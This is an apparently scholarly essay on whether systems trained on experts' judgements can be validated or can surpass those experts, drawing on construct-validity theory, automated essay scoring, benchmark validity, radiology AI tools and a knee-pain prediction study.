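A person still has to choose the cues and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes argues that experts are good at this and much worse at combining the cues. In one of his examples, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease (a cancer), recorded various features and then rated the overall severity. The ratings were almost uncorrelated with how long the patients survived, but the recorded features predicted survival when researchers combined them by regression.

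Dawes's argument applies where more of a cue is always better or always worse, or where someone can recode the cue so that it is. A doctor who simply added up blood pressure readings would miss that both very high and very low ones are bad signs. The way researchers prepare the cues can also affect whether a model is more accurate than the expert. In a study by Robert Libby, 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and their models 72%, so the models seemed to be no improvement. Goldberg then rescaled the financial ratios, some of which had very lopsided distributions, and found that 72% of the models were now more accurate than the officers they were modelled on.

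The table also gives real examples of a problem from the previous section, where the method that agrees more with an expert is less accurate. To fit a judge's regression model, the statistician chooses the weights that make the weighted sum of the cues correlate most highly with the judge's ratings. On the cases used to fit the model, equal weights therefore cannot agree with the judge more than the model does, yet they were more accurate in all five tasks.

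### Chess models and their players

Generative models, which produce text or other output resembling their training data, can also outperform the people they imitate. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next character in written records of online chess games, limiting each model to games by players up to a certain rating. The researchers did not give the models the rules or label which moves were good. Playing against a standard chess program, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached a rating of around 1500.

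The result depends on how the model chooses its moves. After training, the model assigns each move a probability, roughly the share of players who would make it. Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in some position and the rest split evenly among six mistakes. If the model picks moves at random according to these probabilities, it plays the best move 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their idealised setting, a model that picks moves this way cannot do better than the best player it was trained on, because its expected result is the average of all the players' results.

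A setting called temperature controls how strongly the program favours the most probable moves. At a very low temperature it almost always picks the most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players. In the example, it would play the best move almost every time. The chess models surpassed their players only at low temperatures. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, which fits the idea that a weak player can play reasonably well for many moves and then make a blunder that others would have avoided.

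The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better players' moves are less varied, so a vote removes fewer mistakes. A 1000-rated player may play like a 1500-rated player who makes occasional random errors, but the same is not true of 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. The stronger players' moves were less varied, but the researchers could measure this only in positions that came up often, so their explanation remains a hypothesis. They say their experiments show only the removal of errors and give no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

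*From Global to Factor-Wise Expert Composition in Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) illustrates the value of combining different neural networks. Taking a majority vote over three runs of one network improved its score by less than half a point, because the runs shared the network's weaknesses. Two networks of different designs, combined by using the more confident one for each pixel of an answer, scored 6.3 points higher than the better network alone. Similarly, asking one psychologist three times is a poor substitute for asking three psychologists.

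### When most of the sources are wrong

A vote can also make things worse. Suppose that in another position 60% of players fall for a trap and 40% find the best move. A program that plays each move as often as the players do makes the mistake 60% of the time, but one that always plays the majority's move makes it every time.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study when a model can avoid such mistakes. They invented a world of fictional people and places and had simulated experts write sentences about it, some of them false. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts but made their errors independently, a language model trained on their sentences answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Because the wrong answers were scattered, the right answer could be the most common one even when only a small group of experts gave it.

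Abreu and colleagues point out that real people often share misconceptions, so they also tested experts who wrote mostly about subjects they knew. If lawyers write most of the sentences about law, their answers can outnumber a mistake that most people believe. With enough such experts, the model's accuracy was close to 100%, although each expert knew at most a tenth of the facts. This depends on people writing more about subjects they know better, which is plausible for law but less so for nutrition.

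A model may also combine facts that no single expert knows together. One person may know where a composer was born, and another may know which river flows through that town. Abreu and colleagues' model answered 34% of such two-step questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut that did not combine the facts. It answered over 60% correctly when it could write out the intermediate step. The model did more than remove errors in this test, but the test used only a small invented world.

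*REALM* (2026) estimates each annotator's expertise during training, much as Dawid and Skene's method estimates raters' error rates. In its hardest test, the labels came from one reliable annotator and two who labelled almost at random. A model trained in the ordinary way learned their errors, whereas the new method gave the two unreliable annotators' labels less weight and recovered much of the lost accuracy. The method relies on unreliable annotators giving worse labels overall, so it would not help to detect a mistake that the reliable ones also make.

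If every source makes the same mistake, none of these methods can use the judgements to correct it. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser warned in 1965, in a passage that Goldberg quotes, that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information and give it the wrong weight, a model of them will also give it the wrong weight. If all 29 psychologists had given too much weight to the same misleading score on the questionnaire, their average and all 29 models would have done so too. Goldberg's figures might not have revealed the error, because the clinicians who made the diagnoses could have shared it. The chess study had a better criterion in this respect, since a checkmate does not depend on what the players believe.

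## What validity requires beyond agreement

No outcome shows how anxious or creative somebody is as clearly as checkmate shows who won a chess game. People who design psychological tests have struggled with this problem for decades and have proposed several accounts of what makes a measurement valid. The requirements that a system trained on experts' labels must meet depend on which account is used.

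### When the criterion is no better than the test

Psychologists usually validated a test by correlating it with a criterion. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) considers what to do when no criterion is good enough. Suppose a psychologist suspects that people who count the dots in a figure from a drawing test are compulsively rigid, and compares her results with a psychiatrist's ratings of rigidity. One patient did not count the dots, but the psychiatrist rated him as rigid, partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Cronbach and Meehl think that counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters. If the test and the psychiatrist tend to agree, this shows that both reflect some common factor, but not that the test has predicted the truth. The same applies when a system agrees with the labels that experts supply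 for training.

Cronbach and Meehl instead look at everything a score should be connected with. In their view, people explain what anxiety is by stating the laws that relate it to other constructs and to observable things. They call this system of laws a nomological network. A psychologist who claims that a test measures anxiety can derive predictions from the network and check them.

In their invented example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. In further studies, the scores correlate at 0.45 with fellow students' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The last two results count against ambition, so the case for anxiety depends on them as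 well as on the stronger correlations.

A nomological network for an essay-scoring program might include the predictions that third drafts will score higher than first drafts and that a candidate's name will not affect the score. Researchers could test both predictions without an examiner's mark.

A measure can even become more trustworthy than the judgements that first gave people reason to trust it. Cronbach and Meehl call this the "bootstraps" effect. (In the previous section, "bootstrapping" meant modelling a judge, which is a different idea.) People originally judged temperature by touch, and the thermometer roughly agreed with them. But it gave more regular results than touch. For example, samples of the same substance melted at almost the same reading. Physicists eventually developed a theory of heat that explained why mercury expands. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence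 test because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgements. By 1955, if three teachers called a child with an IQ of 135 stupid, Cronbach and Meehl would trust the score and ask what had misled the teachers or held the child back.

These are precedents for a system that surpasses the experts it learned from, but the thermometer is a much stronger one because physics explains its readings in detail, and nobody in 1955 had a comparable theory of intelligence. In both cases agreement with people came first, and later trust depended on other evidence.

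Construct validation also requires people to accept roughly the same network. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one person who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that persuades the second person that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade the first that it does not. The two psychiatrists who disagreed about what makes the limits of AI clear were in a similar position. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with such networks, and that the validity of many popular measures therefore remains unknown.

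### Related and unrelated measures

In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned part of this idea into a practical procedure. Researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and compare all the correlations. They look for convergent evidence, which shows that different measures of the same trait agree, and discriminant evidence, which shows that measures of different traits do not agree too closely.

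Suppose that teachers and a program each mark essays separately for organisation and for grammar. The figures here are invented:

| Marks compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Program's organisation and teachers' organisation | 0.60 |
| Program's organisation and teachers' grammar | 0.58 |
| Program's organisation and program's grammar | 0.90 |
| Teachers' organisation and teachers' grammar | 0.50 |

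The program's mark for organisation predicts the teachers' mark for grammar almost as well as it predicts their mark for organisation, and it correlates much more strongly with the program's own mark for grammar than with either of the teachers' marks. The program may be giving each essay one general mark under two names. Developers who checked only how well it agreed with teachers on organisation would not notice, because that correlation would look respectable on its own.

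### Messick's six aspects

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at Educational Testing Service, treated all such evidence as bearing on the single question of how well evidence and theory support what people conclude from a score and how they use it. He distinguished six aspects of construct validity.

| Aspect | General question | Question about an essay-scoring program |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the tasks cover the construct? | Do the essay questions call for argument as well as correct grammar? |
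| Substantive | Do people get their scores through the relevant mental processes? | Do candidates gain marks by planning and reasoning, or by padding? |
| Structural | Does the scoring match the structure of the construct? | Should long words be able to make up for a missing argument? |
| Generalisability | Do the scores hold for other tasks, settings and groups? | Would the same candidate get a similar mark on another topic? |
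| External | Do the scores relate to other measures as expected? | Do they follow coursework marks more closely than typing speed? |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the scores? | Do schools start to teach whatever the program rewards? |

Agreement with examiners is mainly evidence for the external aspect, and only partial evidence even for that. Messick also described two general ways a test can fail. It can leave out part of the construct, as a writing test does if it ignores argument, or its scores can depend on something irrelevant, such as typing speed. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that irrelevant influences are hard to detect because they can raise or lower a score.

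### Causes or arguments

In 2004 Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden proposed a much simpler account. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A thermometer is valid because heat makes the mercury expand. On this account, a test can be valid before anyone has evidence that it is, and its validity doesn't depend on what people later do with the results.

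Michael Kane instead holds that validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of the scores. He says that people who want to draw a conclusion from a score should state the conclusion, list every assumption it requires, and look for evidence for and against each. They may then have to settle for a weaker conclusion. Kane compares the steps to the spans of a bridge, because nobody can cross if one span fails. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) reports a general consensus that validity is a property of interpretations and uses, which puts Borsboom and colleagues in the minority.

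Some of the conflict is about how to use the word "valid". If an employer chose staff by taking their temperature, Borsboom could say that the thermometer was valid but the employer was foolish to use it for hiring. Kane could say that the readings support conclusions about body heat but not about who will work well. Both would agree that the thermometer measures temperature and that the employer should not choose staff this way.

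The disagreement is more serious when there may be no single attribute underlying the scores. A university might predict students' grades by adding up several unrelated facts about them. On Kane's account, accurate predictions could do much to justify this use. On Borsboom's, the total might be a useful predictor but would not validly measure anything. Similarly, if no common property underlies psychiatrists' ratings of how clearly a chatbot conveys its limits, then on Borsboom's account no argument can make those ratings a valid measure of that clarity. Kane could still accept a more modest interpretation, such as "this is how this psychiatrist would rate the response".

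The two accounts also differ about harm. Kane counts the effects of a use when he assesses whether that use is valid, whereas Borsboom and colleagues hold that a harmful policy based on an accurate test does not make the test invalid.

Freiesleben and Zezulka consider the two accounts complementary, because one explains what validity is and the other how to justify a claim about it. The accounts combine well where the attribute plainly exists, since "the attribute causes the scores" can then be one of the assumptions in Kane's argument. Combining them doesn't resolve the disagreement about harm or about attributes that may not exist.

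To apply the causal condition to any system trained on experts, we can ask whether its output depends on the property the experts were judging or only on something that usually accompanies it.

### Scoring essays by program

Developers have trained essay-scoring programs on examiners' marks for decades. The programs measure features of an essay, such as length, vocabulary and grammatical errors, and the developers weight these features to predict the mark. Foltz (2012) describes fitting a model to each essay question to predict the marks the same examiners would give new answers. Each is therefore a model of the examiners, much as Goldberg's regressions were models of psychologists. Foltz says that developers should check both how well the scores match human marks and how well they fit the construct, but that the most common check is agreement.

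The standard rules for that check come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. They use quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa in which large gaps between marks count much more than small ones:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between the two marks ÷ average squared gap if the marks were paired at random)

A gap of two marks thus counts four times as much as a gap of one. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, summarise the thresholds that testing organisations took from the framework:

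- The weighted kappa or correlation between the program and a human examiner should be at least 0.70. Since 0.70² is 0.49, a correlation at this level means that the program accounts for about half the variation in marks.
- Agreement between program and examiner should be less than 0.10 below the agreement between two examiners.
- The program's average mark should differ from the examiners' average by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

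Suppose two examiners agree with a weighted kappa of 0.82, and the program agrees with an examiner at 0.75. The program's average mark is 3.5, the examiners' is 3.4, and the standard deviation is 1. The program meets all three thresholds. A program that had learned only to copy the examiners' preference for long essays would also meet them if that preference were strong enough.

As well as agreement, Williamson and colleagues want evidence that the program suits the purpose of the test, that its scores relate to independent measures, and that they generalise across tasks and versions of the test. Their framework also covers the consequences for the whole population and for subgroups. These requirements cover much of Messick's list, but only agreement has thresholds simple enough to become rules of thumb.

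### Nonsense with a high mark

Les Perelman, a specialist in teaching and assessing writing, tested such programs with essays from his BABEL Generator, which produces text with long words and a formal style but no coherent meaning. Education Week (2014) reported that one of these essays scored 5.4 out of 6, which put it in the 90th percentile. Perelman took this as proof that the program was "not grading human communication". He says in *BABEL Generator*, his account of the tests, that the nonsense consistently scored high on several programs. One was e-rater, which ETS uses to produce one of the two scores for essays in the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American test for graduate admissions.

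In Kane's terms, someone who relies on an essay score has to take four steps: from the essay to a score that reflects its quality, from that score to the scores the writer would get on other topics and days, from there to the writer's ability outside exams, and finally to a decision such as admission. The first step fails for the nonsense essays, because they get high scores without having the quality the scores are supposed to reflect.

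The agreement figures don't reveal this problem because they come from candidates who were trying to make sense, and in their essays length and vocabulary tend to accompany good writing. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, calls such features numerical proxies and argues that students could put them into any essay, however incoherent. Read literally, the causal condition would not rule out a program that relies on these proxies. Better writers probably write more in the time allowed, so their ability does raise their scores through length. But padding also raises scores through length, so anyone applying the condition has to ask how the attribute affects the score, as Borsboom and colleagues recommend.

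Examiners would presumably have failed the nonsense essays, so including such essays in the test set would have lowered the agreement score. Another flaw may not show up in any comparison with examiners. In a book chapter, Perelman argues that programs match human marks almost entirely because of essay length. If hurried examiners also overvalue length, the program has learned their error, and its agreement with them is high partly because of it.

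Researchers at ETS responded with a detector. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018), by Aoife Cahill, Martin Chodorow and Michael Flor, reports that a program can flag BABEL essays without harming a large set of essays written in good faith. The paper also concedes that BABEL is only one way to fool a scoring program, and that developers need to make their programs cover more of the construct. Perelman replies that the detector solves a problem that does not exist, because he built the generator for research and no student could use it in an exam.

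Perelman is right that detecting his essays does not change what e-rater rewards in all the others. But his essays do not show that the program ranks sincere essays badly, since a proxy can work well as long as nobody exploits it. How long that lasts depends partly on coaching. Cronbach and Meehl note that a test can still be valid if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, but that if coaching improves only the scores, this is a sign of poor validity. A tutor who teaches candidates to add long words improves only their scores.

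### How testers check scoring programs now

According to Casabianca and colleagues, practice in 2023 still relied heavily on the 2012 framework. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* of automated scoring in the state's school tests likewise includes exact agreement and quadratic weighted kappa among its metrics.

ETS researchers have proposed an alternative called the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE). It compares the program's marks with the examiners' "true score", which means the average mark an answer would get if a great many examiners marked it:

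PRMSE = 1 − (average squared error in predicting the true score ÷ variance of the true scores)

A PRMSE of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the program does no better than giving everyone the average mark. Inconsistency in individual examiners' marking lowers the maximum possible kappa but not the maximum PRMSE. Casabianca and colleagues found one question on which the program had a weighted kappa of 0.86 and almost the same average mark as the examiners, but a PRMSE of only 0.25.

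There is no accepted threshold for PRMSE, so researchers tested how much inaccurate marking of one question would affect pupils' results. They used data from 11,532 people who took an English test that helps schools decide which pupils need language support. The program's PRMSE on that question was 0.99, and using its marks instead of an examiner's changed the performance level of about 1% of pupils. The researchers then added random noise until PRMSE fell to 0.46. With the noise added, about 3% of pupils got a different level on the full test, and about 10% did on a shortened version in which the question counted for more.

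In another version, they raised the program's marks by more than half a standard deviation. Weighted kappa was still 0.78, well above 0.70, but about 8% of pupils got a different level on the short test. The limit on differences between averages would have caught this, which is a good reason not to rely on kappa alone.

The true score, despite its name, is only what examiners tend to agree on. PRMSE, like Spearman's correction for noisy marks, therefore accounts for random error but not for errors that examiners share. Casabianca and colleagues acknowledge that a small effect on final results does not show that the scores capture the construct.

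### From a benchmark score to a decision

A benchmark is a public test on which developers compare systems, with fixed data and a fixed way of scoring. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply Kane's approach to benchmarks. In their scheme, a measurement M supports a conclusion I only together with assumptions A, so that M and A jointly imply I. They divide ambitious conclusions into five smaller inferences:

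| Inference | What it concludes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The system will score about the same on new cases of the same kind | The test cases are independent of the system, drawn independently from one population, and numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It will do about as well on other relevant benchmarks | Performance holds up on related problems and data, and the score is informative about other ways of scoring |
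| Conceptualisation | It performs this well at the task itself | The problem captures the essentials of the task, the data represent its categories, and the scoring reflects success |
| Predictability | No system could do much better | The systems are varied, the data plentiful, and the relevant information recorded |
| Decision | People should act on the score in a certain way | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits, treats groups fairly, and has no harmful wider effects |

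Their main example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In its annual contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and the lowest error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Did programs become that much better at recognising images?

When other researchers rebuilt the collection by the same procedure, programs did 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, although their ranking stayed the same. Rankings also carried over well to other image collections, but scores often dropped sharply. Extrapolation therefore works for claims that one program is better than another, but not for claims about how often either is right.

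The labels weaken the conceptualisation. At least ten paid online workers labelled each photograph, and the organisers removed those on which the workers disagreed. This made the labels more accurate but may have left an unusually clear set of pictures. Each photograph also had only one official label, although about 20% could plausibly have had several, so the contest accepted an answer if any of its five guesses matched. Given a picture of a miniature schnauzer sitting on a street, the contest would mark a program right for guessing "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan". It would mark another wrong for guessing "standard schnauzer", "giant schnauzer", "Irish terrier", "mailbox" and "street sign", although all five are plausible labels for the picture. When experts supplied all the labels that fitted each picture, the differences between programs shrank.

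Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about rankings much better than claims about error rates. Kane's procedure is meant to produce weaker conclusions of this kind. The same caution applies to medical systems, since developers who test only on scans that every radiologist read the same way learn little about how the system performs on disputed scans.

If a system cannot match its experts, they may be inconsistent, or they may be using information that the system does not have. Low scores were similarly hard to interpret in a 2017 contest, in which 160 teams tried to predict how teenagers from about 4,200 American families were doing at 15. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for any outcome was 0.23. This does not establish that the outcomes are unpredictable, because the data contained almost 13,000 features,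 far more than the number of families, and lacked some relevant facts. Later interviews suggested that one pupil got better grades than predicted because of support from people outside the immediate family, which the survey had not recorded.

Dividing the argument this way helps people find its weakest step, but it does not show whether a set of questions captures the essentials of a task, which is often the main point in dispute. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, doubt that any dataset could capture the essentials of an ability as broad as "language understanding". They point out that researchers often let a dataset define the task, and assemble the dataset from whatever is available. They also cite Kiri Wagstaff's complaint that "legions" of researchers had pursued the best mushroom classifier without any apparent effect on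 the study of fungi.

Freiesleben and Zezulka are more hopeful. They say that claims about a broad ability such as legal reasoning need a theory that explains the ability and relates it to others, and test cases that the theory connects to the ability. This is essentially Cronbach and Meehl's network, and they admit that these conditions are easier to state than to meet. Some current benchmarks have more basic problems. Caban cites one in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. Even if all the raters agreed on those passes, the passes would not show that the agents could book a flight.

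### Writing the concept down

Stating what they want to measure would make these problems easier to see, but developers often skip this step. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) call it systematization in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*. It turns a broad "background concept", such as empathy or hate speech, into an explicit account that connects the concept to things people can observe. They note that it is tempting instead to have people label examples by their own understanding and use a classifier trained on those labels in place of a definition.

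Their written specifications consist of patterns. Each pattern has a template with blanks, definitions of its key terms, a list of what can fill each blank, and references that justify including the pattern. For example, one pattern of hate-based rhetoric is text that refers to a target group and conveys a hateful expression towards it. The target groups include religious and ethnic groups, and the hateful expressions include slurs, negative stereotypes, and comparisons with animals or disease.

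Writing such a document by hand takes a lot of work, so Agarwal and colleagues tested whether a language model could produce a first draft. In the direct version, they gave OpenAI's o3 model the format and the criteria for a good specification. In the more elaborate version, several copies of the model surveyed the literature, played a panel of experts, and then drafted and criticised a specification. For comparison, they also translated published definitions into the same format. They did this for hate-based rhetoric and for "digital empathy", meaning empathy in conversations with AI.

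Two experts, one for each concept, each spent about 15 hours scoring the results from 1 to 5. All three specifications of hate-based rhetoric scored 1 for clarity. For empathy, the direct version scored 4, but the other two scored 1 and 2. The generated specifications often contradicted themselves. One defined target groups by a list of characteristics, then left some of these out of the permitted values and added others. Another pattern covered claims that a group is inferior, but its values included only traits such as low intelligence and criminality. Someone using it to label posts would not know how to label a claim that a group is ugly.

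Agarwal and colleagues conclude that AI can make systematization more feasible by providing a starting point. This is a modest claim, given the low clarity scores, but it still needs more support. Both experts were co-authors, the study covered only two concepts, and nobody tested whether the drafts save practitioners time or lead to better labels, as the researchers acknowledge.

They also tested how far the specifications draw the same distinctions. They had a language model label the same texts according to two specifications, then used a statistical model to predict one set of labels from the other. The score is the share of uncertainty about one set that the other removes. It was between 0.35 and 0.51 for hate-based rhetoric and between 0.12 and 0.32 for empathy. The specifications seem to divide up the same concept quite differently, although some of the difference may come from unreliable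 labelling. When a second language model labelled the texts, its agreement with the first, measured by kappa, averaged only 0.52.

Systematization closely resembles explication. The background concept corresponds to the explicandum and the specification to the explicatum, and one concept may have several reasonable specifications, as ecological stability does. The criteria are similar too. Clarity and a connection with observable things correspond to exactness, and completeness, which includes covering the background concept, partly corresponds to similarity. The experts also assess whether a specification suits its users, which depends on its purpose.

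The criteria contain no real equivalent of Carnap's fruitfulness. A specification of empathy could be clear, detailed and complete, yet its scores might be unrelated to anything else, such as whether people feel understood or come back for help. Cronbach and Meehl's method could fill this gap, because it tests whether a construct enters into laws that observation confirms. They judge constructs much as Carnap judges explicata, by how many inferences people can build on them. They also say that a construct is at best adopted and never shown to be "correct".

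A written specification also makes disagreements with experts easier to investigate. If the specification excludes a post that experts consider hateful, anyone can find the line responsible and argue for changing or keeping it. Developers of a classifier trained only on labels can add the post to the training data, but they have no written line to argue about.

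## Testing expert-trained systems against outcomes

People can use a written specification to find the line they disagree about, but they can't find out whether a particular patient has cancer by arguing over that line. A biopsy can usually determine this, but such evidence is often slow or expensive to collect, so people choosing a system may do without it.

### Five tools in one hospital

For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months studying the radiology department of a major American hospital, where managers were deciding in 2019 whether to adopt five AI tools. Most of the managers also worked as radiologists. The researchers observed 31 meetings and carried out 22 interviews.

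The managers first looked at the accuracy that developers reported, usually as an area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a tool scores a randomly chosen case with the disease higher than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For the brain tool, the reported figures instead measure how much two outlines overlap.

| Tool | Reported accuracy | Developers' labels | Labels in the hospital's trial |
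|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age from a hand X-ray | 0.989 | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists |
| Cancer on a mammogram | 0.93 | Biopsy results | Mostly one radiologist's judgement |
| Cancer on a breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy, or a doctor's diagnosis after a year | Mostly one radiologist's judgement |
| Urgent chest X-rays | 0.85 to 0.97 | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two radiologists |
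| Outline of a brain tumour | 0.79 to 0.91 | Outlines by experts, which a neuroradiologist revised | Outlines by one neuroradiologist |

The managers then tried each tool on the hospital's own cases, and none met their expectations. When they saw the brain tool's output on a screen, one of them said, "The segmentation is atrocious! It takes half the scalp with it."

In these trials, the hospital scored the tools mainly by their agreement with its own radiologists rather than against outcomes. For the two breast tools, this was weaker evidence than the developers had used. A poor result could therefore mean that the tool was wrong, the radiologists were wrong, or the tool and the radiologists were following different standards. The case involving half the scalp was plainly an error, but the other disagreements were harder to interpret.

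### Bone age and mammograms

To judge a child's bone age, a radiologist finds the closest match to an X-ray of the child's hand in an atlas of standard images. Doctors compare the result with the child's actual age when they treat growth disorders. In the hospital's trial, the tool's answers often differed from those of the two senior radiologists. One manager wondered whether the tool followed a different standard from the one the radiologists had learned. This is quite possible, because radiologists use several atlases and methods, even within one hospital. If so, the tool and the radiologists may each have been right by their own standard, as two ecologists can be about the stability of a grassland.

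The managers had no way to find out, because no further test establishes a child's bone age. They also realised they didn't know how closely their own radiologists agreed with each other, or with themselves on a second reading. They still decided to explore the tool further, partly because the existing method was so uncertain.

Mammograms are different, because a biopsy can show whether a suspicious area is cancerous. The developers had used biopsy results as labels and reported that the tool's AUC was 0.11 higher than the radiologists'. According to one manager, the hospital's trial had many cases where the tool was wrong and many where the radiologist was.

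The managers also learned that radiologists in the earlier research had judged each mammogram without seeing the patient's previous ones. The aim was to give people and the program the same information, but a radiologist who did this with real patients would be committing malpractice. Lebovitz and colleagues say these radiologists supplied the labels, but they also write in their summary that the labels came from biopsies. It seems more likely that the developers compared the tool with these radiologists. If so, the tool's reported lead of 0.11 was over radiologists who lacked information they normally use.

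Biopsy results are incomplete too. Doctors seldom take a biopsy unless something looks suspicious, so a cancer everyone overlooked will be missing from the results. American radiologists miss up to 12% of breast cancers at the first mammogram, and one manager pointed out that finding such errors takes at least a year of follow-up.

### Know-what and know-how

Lebovitz and colleagues explain the managers' difficulties by distinguishing know-what from know-how. Know-what is explicit knowledge that people can record as a result, such as "malignant" or a bone age of seven years. Know-how is the practical skill of reaching a good enough judgement when nobody can be certain. Radiologists look at earlier images, read the patient's history, order another kind of scan or ask a colleague, but a label records only the result. The breast ultrasound tool, for instance, used two cropped images and no clinical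 history.

This explains well why the scores gave managers an incomplete picture, but it doesn't establish that the tools did badly because they lacked know-how. A model can be more accurate than an expert while using less information. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) cites a 1954 review of about 20 studies in which simple statistical models predicted more accurately than human judges in almost every case, even though the models had only part of the judges' information. The hospital's images may also have been part of the problem, since the brain tool's developers had worked with much cleaner ones. The managers had also picked these five tools partly for their impressive scores. Scores that stand out are often partly lucky, so some disappointment was likely even if nothing else had changed.

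A qualitative study of one department can show how managers came to doubt a number they had trusted, but not how often AI tools disappoint hospitals or whether patients would have done better with or without them. Lebovitz and colleagues quote the managers' reactions instead of the trials' scores, so readers cannot tell how large the drop in accuracy was. The managers still continued with three of the tools. One was the chest X-ray tool, which they kept because its errors would affect only the order in which radiologists read the images. The two breast tools stalled, although biopsies give that field better evidence than most.

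All five tools date from 2019 or earlier. Many people now ask language models health questions, but public tests of these models still contain little of the material that radiologists consult. In their 2026 analysis, Rajkomar and colleagues found an imaging report in only 3.8% of questions and text copied from a medical record in 0.6%. They claim only that the tests don't show whether models do worse on such questions. Their own work also depended on expert judgement. They used a language model to sort the questions and had no independent answers to check its labels against, so they asked two doctors whether the labels were reasonable.

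### Training on patients' pain

Developers can sometimes train a system on something other than experts' verdicts. In 2021 the computer scientist Emma Pierson and four colleagues did this for osteoarthritis of the knee. Radiologists usually grade the damage on an X-ray from 0 to 4, using a scale that two British doctors developed in the 1950s by studying white patients. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. Either their extra pain has causes outside the knee, such as stress, or the grade leaves out something inside the knee.

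Pierson's team used X-rays from 4,172 patients who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The patients had also answered questions about pain in each knee, which gave a score from 0 for the worst pain to 100 for none. The team trained a neural network on 2,877 of the patients to predict this score from the X-ray alone, and tested it on the other 1,295. They did not ignore the radiologists completely. Training minimised

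(pain score − predicted score)² + λ × (squared errors in predicting the radiologists' readings)

where λ sets how much the second part counts. The radiologists' readings helped the network to find medically meaningful features, but the patients' reports were the main target.

In the test group, Black patients' scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. To find out how much of this gap the X-rays could account for, the team fitted the regression

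pain score = constant + gap × (1 if the patient is Black, 0 if not) + slope × severity

first with the radiologists' grade as the measure of severity, and then with the network's prediction. The "gap" is the difference that remains between patients whose X-rays are equally severe by that measure.

| Measure of severity | Racial gap that remains | Share of racial gap accounted for | Share of income gap | Share of education gap |
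|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | – | – | – |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% | 16% | 8% |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 points | 43% | 32% | 30% |

These shares are somewhat uncertain, but the ranges for race do not overlap, at 3% to 16% for the grade and 33% to 56% for the network. A network trained only to match the radiologists' grades would probably have accounted for about 9% of the racial gap, like the grades themselves, however well it agreed with them.

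The network used only the X-ray, so it could not take account of a patient's loneliness or money worries unless they left some trace in the picture. Pierson's team therefore conclude that much of the extra pain comes from inside the knee. The network's prediction was still related to pain after the team allowed for race, income and education, and it predicted pain better than the grade did within each group. This suggests that the network had not just learned to recognise race or body weight. Among patients with equal pain at the start, those whose predicted pain was one standard deviation worse also had about 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at follow-up. Cronbach and Meehl wanted this kind of evidence because it connects the measure with something beyond the scores used to build it.

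The results depended on which patients were in the training set, as well as on the choice of target. A network trained without Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with about 4.9 times as much when the training sets were mixed and of the same size.

Pain reports are an imperfect criterion, however, because they can vary with a person's mood and how she uses the questionnaire, as well as with the state of her knee. The network accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. Random variation matters less than a systematic difference in how groups report pain, because a network might learn that difference if the X-rays contained any clue to the group.

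Pain and joint damage are also different constructs. Some people with badly damaged knees feel little pain, and others with almost normal X-rays feel a lot. A surgeon who wants to know how worn a joint is may still prefer the radiologists' grade, especially since Pierson's team could not say which features of the knee their network relied on. Their result shows that a low grade is poor evidence that a patient's pain comes from outside the knee, but not that radiologists graded the X-rays wrongly.

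That matters because patients with higher grades are more likely to get a new knee. The team estimates that if surgeons used the network's prediction instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for surgery would rise from 11% to 22%. Testing whether the additional patients would benefit would require another outcome, how they felt after surgery.

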